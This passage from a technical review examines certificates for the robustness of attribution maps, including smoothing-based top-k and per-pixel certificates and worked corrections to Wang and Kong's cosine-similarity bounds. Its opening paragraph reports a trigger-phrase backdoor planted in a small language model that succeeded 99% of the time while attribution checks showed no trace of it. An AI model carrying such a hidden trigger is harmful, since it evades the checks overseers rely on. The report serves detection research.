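A similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, had a clearer negative result. With a trigger phrase in 20% of one class's training messages, the attack succeeded 99% of the time while coverage stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, and this time the attributions showed no sign of the trigger. The linear classifier's profile consists of its weights, which include one for the cue whether or not the cue appears in a message. The language model check instead used integrated gradients on clean messages, which did not contain the trigger phrase, so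 the phrase could not receive a score. A certificate for the attribution map would also miss the trigger if the triggered inputs lay outside its perturbation budget.

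## Certificates for which features stay on top

Randomised smoothing can certify attributions for a deep network without analysing its weights. The certificate applies to a smoothed attribution, which, like SmoothGrad's, is an average over noisy copies of the input. This average changes slowly as the input changes, however erratic the network is. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used the technique to certify labels. In the same year, Levine and colleagues extended that result to attribution maps and derived a lower bound on top-k overlap.

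### Averaging limits how fast a score can change

Take the score h(x) of one feature and suppose that it always lies between 0 and 1. Its smoothed version is

h̄(x) = average of h(x + η), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Suppose x is a single number and h jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Near zero, an attacker can flip h with an arbitrarily small change. But h̄, the share of noisy copies of x that land above zero, changes gradually. It equals Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At x = 0 the share is 0.5, and decreasing x by 0.25σ lowers it only to 0.40.

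No bounded score can do worse than this jump. For any h with values between 0 and 1,

|Φ⁻¹(h̄(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(h̄(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / σ

This limit on how fast a function can change is called a Lipschitz bound. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it converts a share such as 0.9 into a number of standard deviations, here 1.28. For the jump, the converted score is x/σ, which changes at the maximum rate the bound allows.

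Moving the input by δ moves the entire cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Among all functions with the same average over the old cloud, the one whose average falls most over the new cloud is 1 where the old cloud is densest relative to the new one, and 0 everywhere else. For Gaussian noise, the boundary between these regions is a plane perpendicular to δ, so the worst function jumps from 1 to 0 at that plane. Cohen and colleagues proved this for functions with outputs 0 and 1. Levine and colleagues cover the values in between by treating a score of 0.7 as a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.7. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) independently published a different proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*.

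The argument depends only on the range of h and the distribution of the noise, so it holds for any network and any attribution method whose scores stay within fixed limits.

### From one pair of features to the top k

Let ρ be the ℓ2 budget. Within it, the converted score of feature i can fall by at most ρ/σ, and that of feature j can rise by at most ρ/σ. Feature i therefore stays at least as high as feature j if

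Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄ⱼ

Suppose h̄ᵢ = 0.9 and 2ρ/σ = 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is also about 0.78. Any feature that scores below about 0.78 on the original image provably stays below feature i. In the worst case, a feature at that threshold rises to about 0.85 and feature i falls to the same score.

The gap the condition requires depends on the scores themselves. With the same budget and noise, a feature scoring 0.5 is guaranteed to stay above only those scoring below 0.31, a gap of 0.19, while a feature scoring 0.99 is guaranteed to stay above any scoring below about 0.97.

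A counting argument gives the top-k certificate. The smoothed scores are sorted from highest to lowest, and i is the largest rank whose score provably stays above the score at rank 2k − i. At least i of the original top k features then remain in the top k.

Suppose instead that fewer than i remained. Then at least k − i + 1 features from outside the old top k would have entered, and the one with the lowest original rank would have come from place 2k − i + 1 or below. But the i highest features all stay above every feature from those places, so they would also be in the new top k, which contradicts the assumption.

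For example, let k = 3, let the sorted scores be 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.10, and keep 2ρ/σ = 0.5. For i = 2, the condition compares the second score with the fourth. A feature scoring 0.90 is guaranteed to stay above any feature scoring up to 0.78, and the fourth scores 0.75, so at least two of the top three remain. The third feature has no such guarantee against the fourth, because its score of 0.80 only guarantees that it stays above features scoring up to 0.63.

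In general, the certificate shows how many features stay in the top k, but not which ones. Suppose k = 10 and i = 5, so the five highest features stay above everything from place 15 down. The nine features in places 6 to 14 could still overtake four of those five. The overlap would then be six, which satisfies the certificate, even though four of the five highest features would have left the top ten.

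The bound is also stricter than the attack problem requires. It covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that change the label.

### What a finite number of samples costs

Nobody can compute the exact average h̄ for a deep network, so a certificate has to use an estimate from q noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, limits the error for all n features at once. With probability p, no estimate is off by more than

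c = √( ln(2n / (1 − p)) / (2q) )

The certificate must then hold even if the higher score is c too high and the lower one c too low. This adds at least 2c to the required gap, even when the budget is nearly zero.

A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With p = 0.95 and the 50 samples recommended for SmoothGrad, c is 0.395, so two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 must differ by at least 0.79. With 8,192 samples, c falls to 0.031 and the minimum gap to 0.062, so the feature in the earlier example with an estimated score of 0.9 is safe from scores up to 0.70 instead of 0.78. With 50 samples, that feature is not provably safe from any score.

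Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and an error of 0.01 would take about 78,000. A smaller image hardly helps because n appears inside a logarithm. With 50 samples, c would still be 0.32 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

The certificate covers only the comparison between the sampled map of the original image and the exact average map for the perturbed image. Anyone who also estimates the second map from samples has to allow for the additional sampling error.

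### Why scores of 0 and 1 give better bounds

The original SmoothGrad averages gradients, which have no fixed range, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Levine and colleagues first tried scaling each noisy map so that its largest absolute value is 1. Even with 8,192 samples, the certificates guaranteed almost no overlap. For a version that averages squared gradients, the best certified overlap was 0.00023, or about 7 of the 30,106 features in the top k.

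The scaling is probably the cause. If a few gradients are far larger than the rest, dividing by the largest pushes nearly all other scores towards zero. Two features might then have average scores of 0.05 and 0.03, and no realistic number of samples could separate them reliably.

Sparsified SmoothGrad, the method that Levine and colleagues certify, sets the highest-scoring fraction s of each noisy map to 1 and everything else to 0 before averaging. A feature's smoothed score is then the share of noisy copies in which it is in the top fraction. If the two features above are in the top fraction in 90% and 10% of copies, their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the gap is easy to certify. However, the method discards how much one feature outscored another in each copy.

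An intermediate version, which sets the lowest scores to 0 but keeps the relative sizes of the rest, supports this explanation. Without clipping at the top, its certificates were again almost empty. Clipping the highest 1% of scores to 1 made the certificates nearly as good as those of the fully binary map. A few extreme gradients therefore seem to have ruined the bound.

Binary scores also allow a guarantee for individual features. In every noisy copy, exactly sn features score 1, so the averages add up to sn. A feature that ranks in the top sn in at least half of the copies has an average of at least 0.5. With s = 0.1, σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 samples, it provably stays above every feature whose average is at most 0.32. Fewer than 0.1n/0.32 ≈ 0.31n features can have an average above 0.32, so a feature whose median rank is in the top 10% stays in the top 31%.

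### ImageNet certificates for a very small budget

Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 ImageNet images and a pre-trained ResNet-50, with k set to a fifth of all input values. Sparsified SmoothGrad achieved much larger certified overlaps than the scaled version. The overlaps compared were those that 60% of the images met or exceeded, so the guarantees for the other 40% were weaker.

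The ℓ2 budget was ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker could therefore change at most 58 of the 150,528 values by one grey level each (1/255), the smallest change possible in an ordinary image file. An ℓ∞ attack with the common budget of 8/255 can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 12, 400 times as long. The experiment showed that certificates for ImageNet maps can be non-empty, but it did not cover the attacks that had raised concerns about attribution maps.

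For larger perturbations, there are only attack results. On 144 CIFAR-10 images, the intermediate version with clipping was much more robust to attack than plain SmoothGrad. It was about as robust as the version with squared gradients, even though that version had almost no certificate on ImageNet. A map with little or no certificate is therefore not necessarily fragile, because the proof technique may suit that map badly.

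### A bound from Rényi differential privacy

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, set out to tighten the bound and to extend it to other norms. Differential privacy is a property of randomised computations whose output distribution hardly changes when the input changes slightly. Its Rényi version measures the change between two distributions P and Q by the Rényi divergence

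D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln( average over Q of (P/Q)^α )

for an order α above 1. The divergence is zero if the distributions agree and grows as they move apart.

Their argument starts with the divergence between the noisy versions of two images, which is αL²/(2σ²) if the originals are an ℓ2 distance L apart. Computing something from the noisy versions, such as an attribution map, can't increase this divergence, so the average maps of the two images must also be close in this sense.

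The next step is to calculate the least divergence an attacker would need to push the overlap below β. The attacker has to move a certain number of features out of the top k, and the way to do this with the least divergence is to equalise the scores of the lowest features in the top k and the highest ones outside it. If this needs more divergence than the budget L allows, the overlap provably stays at β or above.

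The method, Rényi-Robust-Smooth, replaces the scores in each noisy map with values that depend only on rank and fall along a smooth curve. The noise is Laplace for ℓ1 budgets and Gaussian for ℓ2 budgets. For higher norms it follows a generalised normal distribution, which has a flatter top and steeper sides than a Gaussian.

Liu and colleagues state that their bounds are tighter than existing ones for every such norm, but they report a comparison only for ℓ∞. The claim fails for ℓ2 when, for example, four features rank first in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of noisy copies and these shares are used as their scores. The Rényi argument then guarantees that the top two features stay the same for perturbations up to 0.14σ, while the pairwise condition of Levine and colleagues guarantees this up to 0.16σ. The Rényi argument could still give the stronger guarantee when many features have to change places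 together, since it accounts for all the swaps together and the pairwise condition covers only two features at a time.

The older certificate is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ perturbation can be √n times as long in the ℓ2 norm, so converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ divides the certified budget by √n, or 388 for an ImageNet image. The new bound avoids this factor, but the published proof appears to have a gap. It calculates the divergence for a single pixel value that moves by L, while an ℓ∞ attacker can move all n values by L at once. With independent noise on each value, the divergences add up, but the proof doesn't sum them. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 and a shift of 8/256, the divergence is about 0.05 for one value and more than 7,000 for all 150,528 values in an ImageNet image.

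The experiments can't answer the question. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a VGG-16 network and gradient saliency maps, with 50 noisy copies per image.

| Size of the ℓ∞ attack | Top-k overlap after the attack | Claimed lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| 0.03 | 0.656 | 0.508 |
| 0.04 | 0.628 | 0.271 |

The attack never broke the bound in the table, but it was designed for the plain gradient map, not the smoothed one. At a size of 0.02 it still came within 0.002 of the claimed minimum, so a slightly stronger attack aimed at the smoothed map might go below it. The ℓ∞ bound remains a claim, not an established certificate, until someone closes the gap in the proof or runs such an attack.

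As an empirical defence, the method outperformed Sparsified SmoothGrad. Its overlap under the same attack was about 10% higher, and the gap was larger with fewer noisy copies. The overlaps were 60.8% and 47.7% with 15 copies, and 65.7% and 57.0% with 30. Its top pixels also fell inside the labelled object more often. This may be because its rank-based scores keep more information from each noisy copy than a 0 or a 1 does.

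### Certifying one pixel at a time

Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately to show readers which pixels they can trust. They treat the attribution map as a segmentation that labels each pixel "important" or "unimportant". This let them use a certificate for segmentation models that Fischer and colleagues published in 2021.

The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and compute an attribution map, with any attribution method.
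2. Set the top K% of pixels to 1 and the others to 0.
3. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies and count how often each pixel gets a 1.
4. Certify a pixel as important if a statistical test confirms that its probability of getting a 1 is above a threshold τ, and as unimportant if the test confirms the same for a 0. Otherwise abstain.

The certified budget, or radius, is the same for every pixel that receives a verdict:

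R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

With the default values of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67 and R is 0.10. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the maps less consistent, so the method abstains more often. A higher threshold τ also gives a larger radius, but fewer pixels meet the threshold.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows an attacker to change 650 of the 150,528 values by one grey level. This perturbation is larger than in the ImageNet test by Levine and colleagues, but still very small.

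The maps show certified important pixels in colour, certified unimportant ones in white and the rest in grey. Overlaying the results for several values of K gives a hierarchy of importance. In one picture of a fish, the certified pixels cover the whole fish at K = 50 and mark its eye at K = 5.

### What a certified pixel guarantees

Suppose a pixel is in the top K% with a probability above τ over the noisy copies of the original image. The Lipschitz bound implies that a perturbation shorter than R can lower the pixel's converted score by less than R/σ, which equals Φ⁻¹(τ). The score therefore stays above zero, and the probability stays above Φ(0), which is one half. This means that a pixel certified as important is still in the top K% of most noisy copies of the perturbed image.

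This is weaker than the theorem that Anani and colleagues quote, under which the procedure gives the same result for the perturbed image. If the probability is 0.80 for the original image, it could fall to 0.57 near the edge of the radius. That is still a majority but is below the threshold of 0.75, so the procedure would abstain. Guaranteeing the same result throughout the radius requires an original probability above 0.91.

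The guarantee also does not cover the ordinary attribution map, which is computed from a single image without noise. In that map, a pixel certified as important could drop out of the top K% after a tiny perturbation, so anyone relying on the certificate has to display the smoothed map.

Anani and colleagues work at 99.9% confidence, which leaves a small chance that the sampling was misleading. How strict this is depends on whether the confidence applies to each pixel or to the whole map. For a single pixel, a standard binomial test at τ = 0.75 requires at least 89 of the 100 noisy copies to agree. Of the pixels whose true probability is not above τ, up to one in a thousand would still pass, or up to about 50 in a map of 50,176 pixels. For the confidence to hold for all pixels jointly, the simplest correction would require 96 copies to agree.

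The same test explains why no attribution method in the paper had any certified pixels at τ = 0.95. For a pixel exactly at the threshold, all 100 copies would agree by chance with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006. This is above the permitted 0.001, so no pixel could have passed. Passing would have required at least 135 copies, all in agreement.

### Three measures of a certified map

Anani and colleagues evaluate certified maps in three ways. The first measure, %certified, is the share of pixels for which the method does not abstain. It counts pixels certified as unimportant as well as those certified as important, so a map can score high without having any certified important pixels. At K = 5, a method that certified all of the bottom 95% as unimportant and abstained on the rest would score 95%.

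Certified GridPG measures localisation. It joins four images with different labels into a 2 × 2 grid, computes the map for one of the labels, and reports the share of certified important pixels that fall in the correct image. Pixels scattered at random would score about 25%. Because the measure ignores abstentions, a map with only a few well-placed certified pixels can score very highly.

They measure faithfulness with a deletion test like that of Bhusal and colleagues. They remove the certified important pixels, starting with those certified at the smallest K, and record how far the network's confidence falls. The deletions can also disturb the network in other ways.

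Anani and colleagues say the first two measures are themselves certified, meaning they stay constant within the radius. That would follow from the theorem as quoted but not from the majority guarantee, since pixels may switch to an abstention.

### Results for twelve attribution methods

The experiments covered twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The main comparison used 100 validation images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence, so the methods may look better than they would on images that are harder to classify. Each method produced one map at the input layer and one at the last layer that still has a spatial layout, and the second map was enlarged to the size of the image.

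| Attribution method | Certified pixels at the input layer | Certified pixels at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | most of all methods | many, including on the transformer |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | second most | more than at the input layer |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | almost none | most of all on convolutional networks, but in uninformative patterns |
| Integrated gradients, input × gradient | almost none | more than at the input layer |
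| Occlusion | few | many |
| CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Layer-CAM | few, and poorly located | many on convolutional networks, few on the transformer |

RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by how well the network still recognises the object. LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. Both methods also located objects well, and deleting their certified pixels at the input layer caused the steepest falls in confidence. Anani and colleagues conclude that these two methods have the best overall balance, although they did not test LRP on the transformer.

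RISE has a built-in advantage because each of its maps is already an average over 6,000 random masks. But each mask requires a pass through the network, so certifying one image with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 passes.

Integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels at the input layer. For an ordinary network, noise of σ = 0.15 already changes their ranking of pixels so much that few can be certified. This matters because most experiments with attribution-targeted training measured integrated gradients.

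Gradient maps show why the three measures should be read together. At the input layer they had the highest localisation score at R = 0.10, but that score was based on very few certified pixels. At the final layer of a convolutional network, nearly every pixel was certified because the maps had almost the same grid pattern for every image, so changing the image hardly affected them. Localisation at that layer was no better than random, although deleting the pixels still caused a steep fall in confidence. Anani and colleagues suspect that the regular holes left by the deletions disrupted the network's predictions.

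All methods had more certified pixels at the final layer than at the input. One likely reason is that final-layer maps are coarse. For ViT-B/16, the final map has only 14 × 14 values, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Neighbouring pixels therefore change together, and noise is less likely to reorder them. This makes the certificate easier to obtain, but it supports only coarse statements about where the evidence is.

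Certification also filtered out some errors. At the input layer, most gradient-based methods located the correct image better after certification, presumably because misplaced scores were less stable under noise. Raising τ from 0.60 to 0.75 also improved localisation for most methods.

### Work from 2026

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy still lists certifying a bounded change in the attribution map as a research direction. The certificates above already do this for smoothed maps, with small ℓ2 budgets and rank-based measures, but not for ordinary maps.

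Some of the same researchers have since extended the method from certifying pixels to certifying circuits, the sets of neurons or connections in a network that carry out a particular behaviour (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Circuits*). Algorithms find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and swapping a few examples can change the result. The new method runs such an algorithm on many random subsets of the examples, and for each component it either decides whether the component is in the circuit or abstains.

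Each run deletes every example with probability p_del. If an attacker edits r examples, there is a probability of p_del^r that a run deletes all of them, and the edits then make no difference. A component's share of votes can therefore change by at most 1 − p_del^r. It keeps its majority if τ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least one half, which gives the radius

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log(p_del) ⌋

With p_del = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, the majority verdict stays the same after any five edits. In tests on image networks and the language model GPT-2, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components and were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones. The guarantee covers only changes to the set of examples, so it does not protect against a perturbed input.

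Recent work also develops smoothing for purposes other than attribution maps. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the same Lipschitz bound to a network's internal features. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for ways to certify labels less often. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying labels almost ten times faster by replacing the network with a linear approximation near the input and calculating how noise affects the approximation.

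The linear shortcut would not apply directly to gradient maps. The saliency map of a linear approximation is the same at every input, so the calculation would miss the changes that a certificate has to bound. Approximating the map itself would require the same second derivatives that make attribution-targeted training computationally demanding.

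## Certificates for the angle between two attribution maps

The certificates for top-k overlap depend on the ranks of the scores, not their size. Wang and Kong instead proposed two bounds on cosine similarity, which limit the angle between the original map and the perturbed one. Neither is a certificate for an ordinary deep network. Their 2023 bound assumes that the map changes linearly near the image. Their 2024 theorem doesn't need this assumption, but the last step of its proof is wrong, and once that step is corrected, the values in its main tables give no guarantee.

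### A bound from the derivative of the map

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, start from a first-order approximation of the attribution map:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + Hδ

The matrix H contains the derivative of every score in the map with respect to every input feature. For a saliency map that keeps the signs of the gradient, H is the Hessian of the network's score. ReLU networks again need the Softplus substitution.

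The theorem assumes that the approximation is exact everywhere within the budget. The map then changes by exactly Hδ, and for an ℓ2 budget ε the length of this change is at most

T = ξε

where ξ is the largest singular value of H, the most by which H can stretch a vector. For a Hessian, ξ is the same as κ, the quantity that curvature penalties try to reduce during training.

An ℓ∞ budget is harder to handle because finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard. One workaround is to multiply the ℓ2 bound by √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and Kong prefer the bound ε√(Σ|Pᵢⱼ|), where P = HHᵀ. Their bound is much smaller when P is nearly diagonal, as their heat maps suggest it is for integrated gradients.

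Requiring the perturbation to keep the label does not improve the ℓ2 bound. The opposite perturbations +εv and −εv both change the map by ξε. In the linear approximation, the boundary with the runner-up label is a plane that does not pass through the original image, so at least one of them stays on the correct side of it.

To get from a distance to an angle, picture a ball of radius T around the tip of g(x). The perturbed map must end somewhere in this ball. The direction that deviates most from g(x) just touches the ball, and there the sine of the angle is T/‖g(x)‖. Hence

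cos(g(x), g(x + δ)) ≥ √(1 − T²/‖g(x)‖²)

For example, if g(x) = (3, 4), ξ = 10 and ε = 0.1, then T = 1 and the map has length 5, so the angle is at most about 11.5 degrees and the cosine similarity is at least about 0.98. If T is at least the map's length, the ball contains the origin and the formula gives no limit on the angle.

### Maps that crossed the bound

Wang and Kong computed their bounds for integrated gradients on networks trained with six methods, including label-only training, TRADES and several attribution-targeted losses. The ranges below cover all six methods, except for ImageNet, where the figures are for a network with standard training.

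| Data and budget | Bound on the angle | Average angle under attack | Attacked maps beyond T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2, 0.05 | 6.9° to 7.3° | 1.9° to 3.7° | 1.3% to 6.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ2, 0.05 | 8.8° to 13.0° | 5.5° to 10.1° | 0% to 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.1 | 3.8° to 4.8° | 0.3° to 2.7° | 0% to 0.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.1 | 8.1° | 7.8° | 3.1% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.05 | 26° to 64° | 11° to 18° | none |
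| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 35° to 45° | 22° to 31° | none |

A certificate should never be violated, so the violations in the last column show that the ℓ2 bound is not a certificate. They are stronger evidence against the bound than their number suggests, because Wang and Kong tested ℓ2 budgets with a 20-step PGD attack of the kind used against labels, which did not target the map. Only the ℓ∞ tests used the top-k attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, which does target the map. The ℓ∞ bound held, perhaps because it sums absolute values and ignores cancellation, which leaves slack for errors in the linear approximation.

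Wang and Kong handle the violations with a corrected bound T′ = cξε, where

c = max{ 1, ‖g(x + εv) − g(x)‖ / (ξε) }

and v is the direction that H stretches most. Multiplying out, T′ is simply the larger of the linear estimate and the change they measured at one perturbation. No attacked map crossed T′. But measuring the change at one perturbation is an attack, and an attack can't rule out a larger change elsewhere. The theorem behind T′ needs a c that works for every perturbation in the budget.

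The linear estimate can be poor. For an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the correction raised the average bound from 0.16 to 0.52. The bounds on the angle use the uncorrected T.

Wang and Kong defend local linearity by reporting that the approximation error on CIFAR-10 was 0.07 to 0.09, while the average map had a length of 3.47. It is more relevant to compare the error with the change that the bound is supposed to limit, and at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 the bounds were only 0.08 to 0.12.

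Some of the appendix figures also need care. T is proportional to ε, yet for the label-trained CIFAR-10 network it increases fivefold, from 0.25 at ε = 0.1 to 1.27 at ε = 0.3, although ε only triples. The larger figure would fit ε = 0.5. If the attacks used ε = 0.3, they tested a looser bound than the formula gives.

### One point says little about its neighbours

The linear bound fails for the earlier rippled score, x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁). Its second derivative in x₁ is −10,000 sin(1000x₁), which is zero at x₁ = 0. So H = 0 there, and the bound on the map's change is zero for any budget. But moving x₁ by 0.00167 changes the map from (11, 1) to (0, 1).

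Softplus networks have the same problem near the kinks of the ReLU. For the score softplus(x₁) + x₂ with β = 1000, the map at x₁ = −0.05 is practically (0, 1) and the second derivative is about 10⁻¹⁹, so the bound is again practically zero. Increasing x₁ by 0.1 crosses the kink and rotates the map by 45 degrees, to (1, 1). Raising β makes the Softplus network a closer approximation of the ReLU network, but also lowers the bound at nearly every point.

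A proof would require a limit on the second derivatives at every point within the budget. The 2023 bound is better seen as a diagnostic that takes little compute, and it may be a decent one. In the ℓ∞ tests, networks with a higher Kendall's τ under attack tended to have smaller bounds on the angle. On MNIST, ART had a τ of 0.14 and a bound of 64 degrees, while TRADES combined with IGR had a τ of 0.45 and a bound of 27 degrees.

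### Averaging over a ball

The 2024 theorem avoids second derivatives by smoothing the map. It averages over noise drawn uniformly from a ball instead of the Gaussian noise in the rank certificates. The averaging itself was not new. As a published review of *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (NeurIPS, 2020) describes, that paper had already averaged saliency maps over a uniform distribution to steady them in pretrained networks. Wang and Kong's contribution was a claimed lower bound on the cosine similarity. The argument has four steps:

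1. Define the smoothed map h(x) as the average of g over all points within an ℓ2 distance r of x. Assume that no map g is longer than some number M.
2. The smoothed map of the perturbed image, h(x + δ), is the average over a ball of the same size centred on x + δ. Where the two balls overlap, the same points contribute to both averages, so these contributions cancel in the difference.
3. Only the two crescents outside the overlap are left. If V_U is their combined volume and V_S the volume of one ball, the smoothed map moves by a distance a of at most M × V_U/V_S.
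4. Write c for the length of h(x). The cosine similarity is then claimed to be at least T = c/√(c² + a²), with a at its limit.

The first three steps are correct and need no assumption about curvature. If the balls share 90% of their volume, each crescent is 10% of a ball and V_U/V_S = 0.2. With M = 5, the smoothed map changes by at most 1. If the map's length is c = 2, the claimed bound is 2/√5, or 0.89.

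Wang and Kong computed T for integrated gradients:

| Claimed lower bound on cosine similarity | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training, ε = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, IGR, ε = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| MNIST, standard training, ε = 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MNIST, IGR, ε = 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, standard training, ε = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
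| ImageNet, standard training, ε = 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

They also solved the formula for the largest perturbation allowed at a chosen T. With r = 3.5 and T = 0.9, this was about 0.40 to 0.42 on MNIST and 0.27 to 0.28 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, none of the 200,000 attacked images for each setting produced a violation.

### The error in the last step

The check that follows is not in the published paper, but it needs only school calculus. The smoothed map has length c and moves by a distance a, in a direction that makes an angle θ with it. The cosine similarity between the old and new maps is

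F(θ) = (c + a cos θ) / √(c² + 2ac cos θ + a²)

and the worst case is the θ that makes F smallest. Wang and Kong put it at cos θ = 0, where the map moves exactly sideways. Write u for cos θ and differentiate:

dF/du = a²(a + cu) / (c² + 2acu + a²)^(3/2)

At u = 0 this is positive, so F keeps falling as u drops below zero. The derivative vanishes at u = −a/c, and if a is smaller than c this is the true minimum:

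F = √(1 − a²/c²)

The worst allowed change to the attribution map points sideways and slightly backwards, because shortening the map lets the sideways part turn it further. The paper's derivative with respect to θ is correct, but the paper wrongly says it is zero at cos θ = 0.

In the example, h(x) = (2, 0) and a = 1. A perpendicular move of length 1 gives (2, 1) and a cosine of 0.894. The move (−0.5, 0.866), also of length 1, gives (1.5, 0.866) and a cosine of 0.866, so the claimed minimum of 0.894 is too high.

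The proof is wrong, and the theorem is also false as stated. Suppose that g is (1.94, 0.48) in the overlap, (2.5, −4.33) in the crescent around x and (−2.5, 4.33) in the other crescent. None of these maps is longer than M = 5. Averaging the overlap value with each crescent value, with weights of 90% and 10%, gives the two smoothed maps above, (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.866), whose cosine similarity is below the claimed lower bound.

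The corrected formula is the one Wang and Kong had derived for their linear bound a year earlier, with the same picture of a ball around the tip of the map. In terms of the claimed value T, it becomes √(2 − 1/T²):

| Claimed bound | Corrected bound | Largest angle it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 19° |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 29° |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 49° |
| 0.71 or less | no positive bound | 90° or more |

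This weakens high claimed bounds only slightly but leaves low ones with no guarantee. A claimed bound of 0.71 means that a is as large as c, so the smoothed map could move by its own length and shrink to zero. Any larger move could reverse its direction. The highest value in the paper's main MNIST table is 0.64 and the highest for ImageNet is 0.30, so none of these entries gives a positive bound.

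No correction to the theorem appears to have been published. In 2025, Anani and colleagues listed both of Wang and Kong's bounds among earlier certification methods, without distinguishing them from the bounds whose proofs hold.

### Values above the formula's own ceiling

The tables have another problem, independent of the algebra. An average of maps no longer than M can't be longer than M, so c is at most M. If the balls don't overlap, V_U/V_S = 2 and the claimed bound can be at most 1/√5, or 0.447. At r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, the balls for an MNIST image share about 4.5% of their volume, which raises the maximum to 0.46. But the MNIST table gives 0.51 for standard training and 0.64 for IGR, and 17 of its 39 values are above what the formula allows.

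The perturbation sizes for T = 0.9 are also inconsistent with the formula. At r = 3.5, an MNIST perturbation of 0.40 leaves an overlap of about 11%, but the formula requires at least 76% for this T. Correcting the claims from 0.90 to 0.87 is therefore not enough to make them valid.

One possible explanation is that M was too small. Wang and Kong say that integrated gradients are well bounded because of completeness, but completeness limits only the sum of the scores. For example, the map (100, −100) sums to zero but has a length of 141. A valid M must bound the map's length at every point in both balls, and taking the largest length in a sample of points does not guarantee such a bound.

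A simple remedy is to divide each noisy map by its own length before averaging, which makes M equal to 1 for every network. The length c of the average would then measure how well the noisy maps agree in direction, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

### Why the balls barely overlap

A radius seven times the perturbation sounds like ample room for overlap, and in one dimension it is. Two intervals of half-width 3.5, shifted by 0.5, share 93% of their length. In many dimensions the overlap almost disappears:

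| Input | Number of values d | Shared volume at r = 3.5, ε = 0.5 | Perturbation that leaves half the volume shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 1 | 93% | 3.5 |
| MNIST | 784 | 4.5% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.007% | 0.085 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | less than 10⁻¹⁶⁰ | 0.012 |

The reason is that a random point in a high-dimensional ball lies nearly r from the centre, but this distance is spread over d directions, so the point is typically only r/√d from the centre along any one of them. For an ImageNet image with r = 3.5, this is 0.009, or about two grey levels. A perturbation of 0.5 moves the ball more than 50 times that far along one direction, so the old and new balls share almost no volume, even though their centres are close compared with r.

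The fraction of each ball's volume that is shared is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable is further from zero than ε√d/(2r). The paper's condition for using its method, r > ε/2, only ensures that the balls overlap.

The proof's only information about the perturbed map comes from the overlap between the balls. A positive bound requires a < c, and c is at most M, so the balls must share more than half their volume. On ImageNet with r = 3.5, this limits the perturbation to 0.012, enough to change nine of the 150,528 values by one grey level. This is the best case, in which all the noisy maps are identical and have the greatest length M allows.

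Without overlap, the claimed bound would be c/√(c² + 4M²). Neither c nor M depends on the perturbation size ε, so the bound would stay constant as ε grows. But the ImageNet values at r = 3.5 fall from 0.30 to 0.25 and then 0.20 as ε increases from 0.5 to 1.0 and then 2.0.

A larger radius restores the overlap but adds more noise. Wang and Kong calculate that an ImageNet bound of 0.9 at ε = 0.5 needs a radius of 74.6, which they take as a sign of how hard ImageNet is to defend. With the corrected formula and a valid M, the radius would have to be at least 350. That means noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure the picture.

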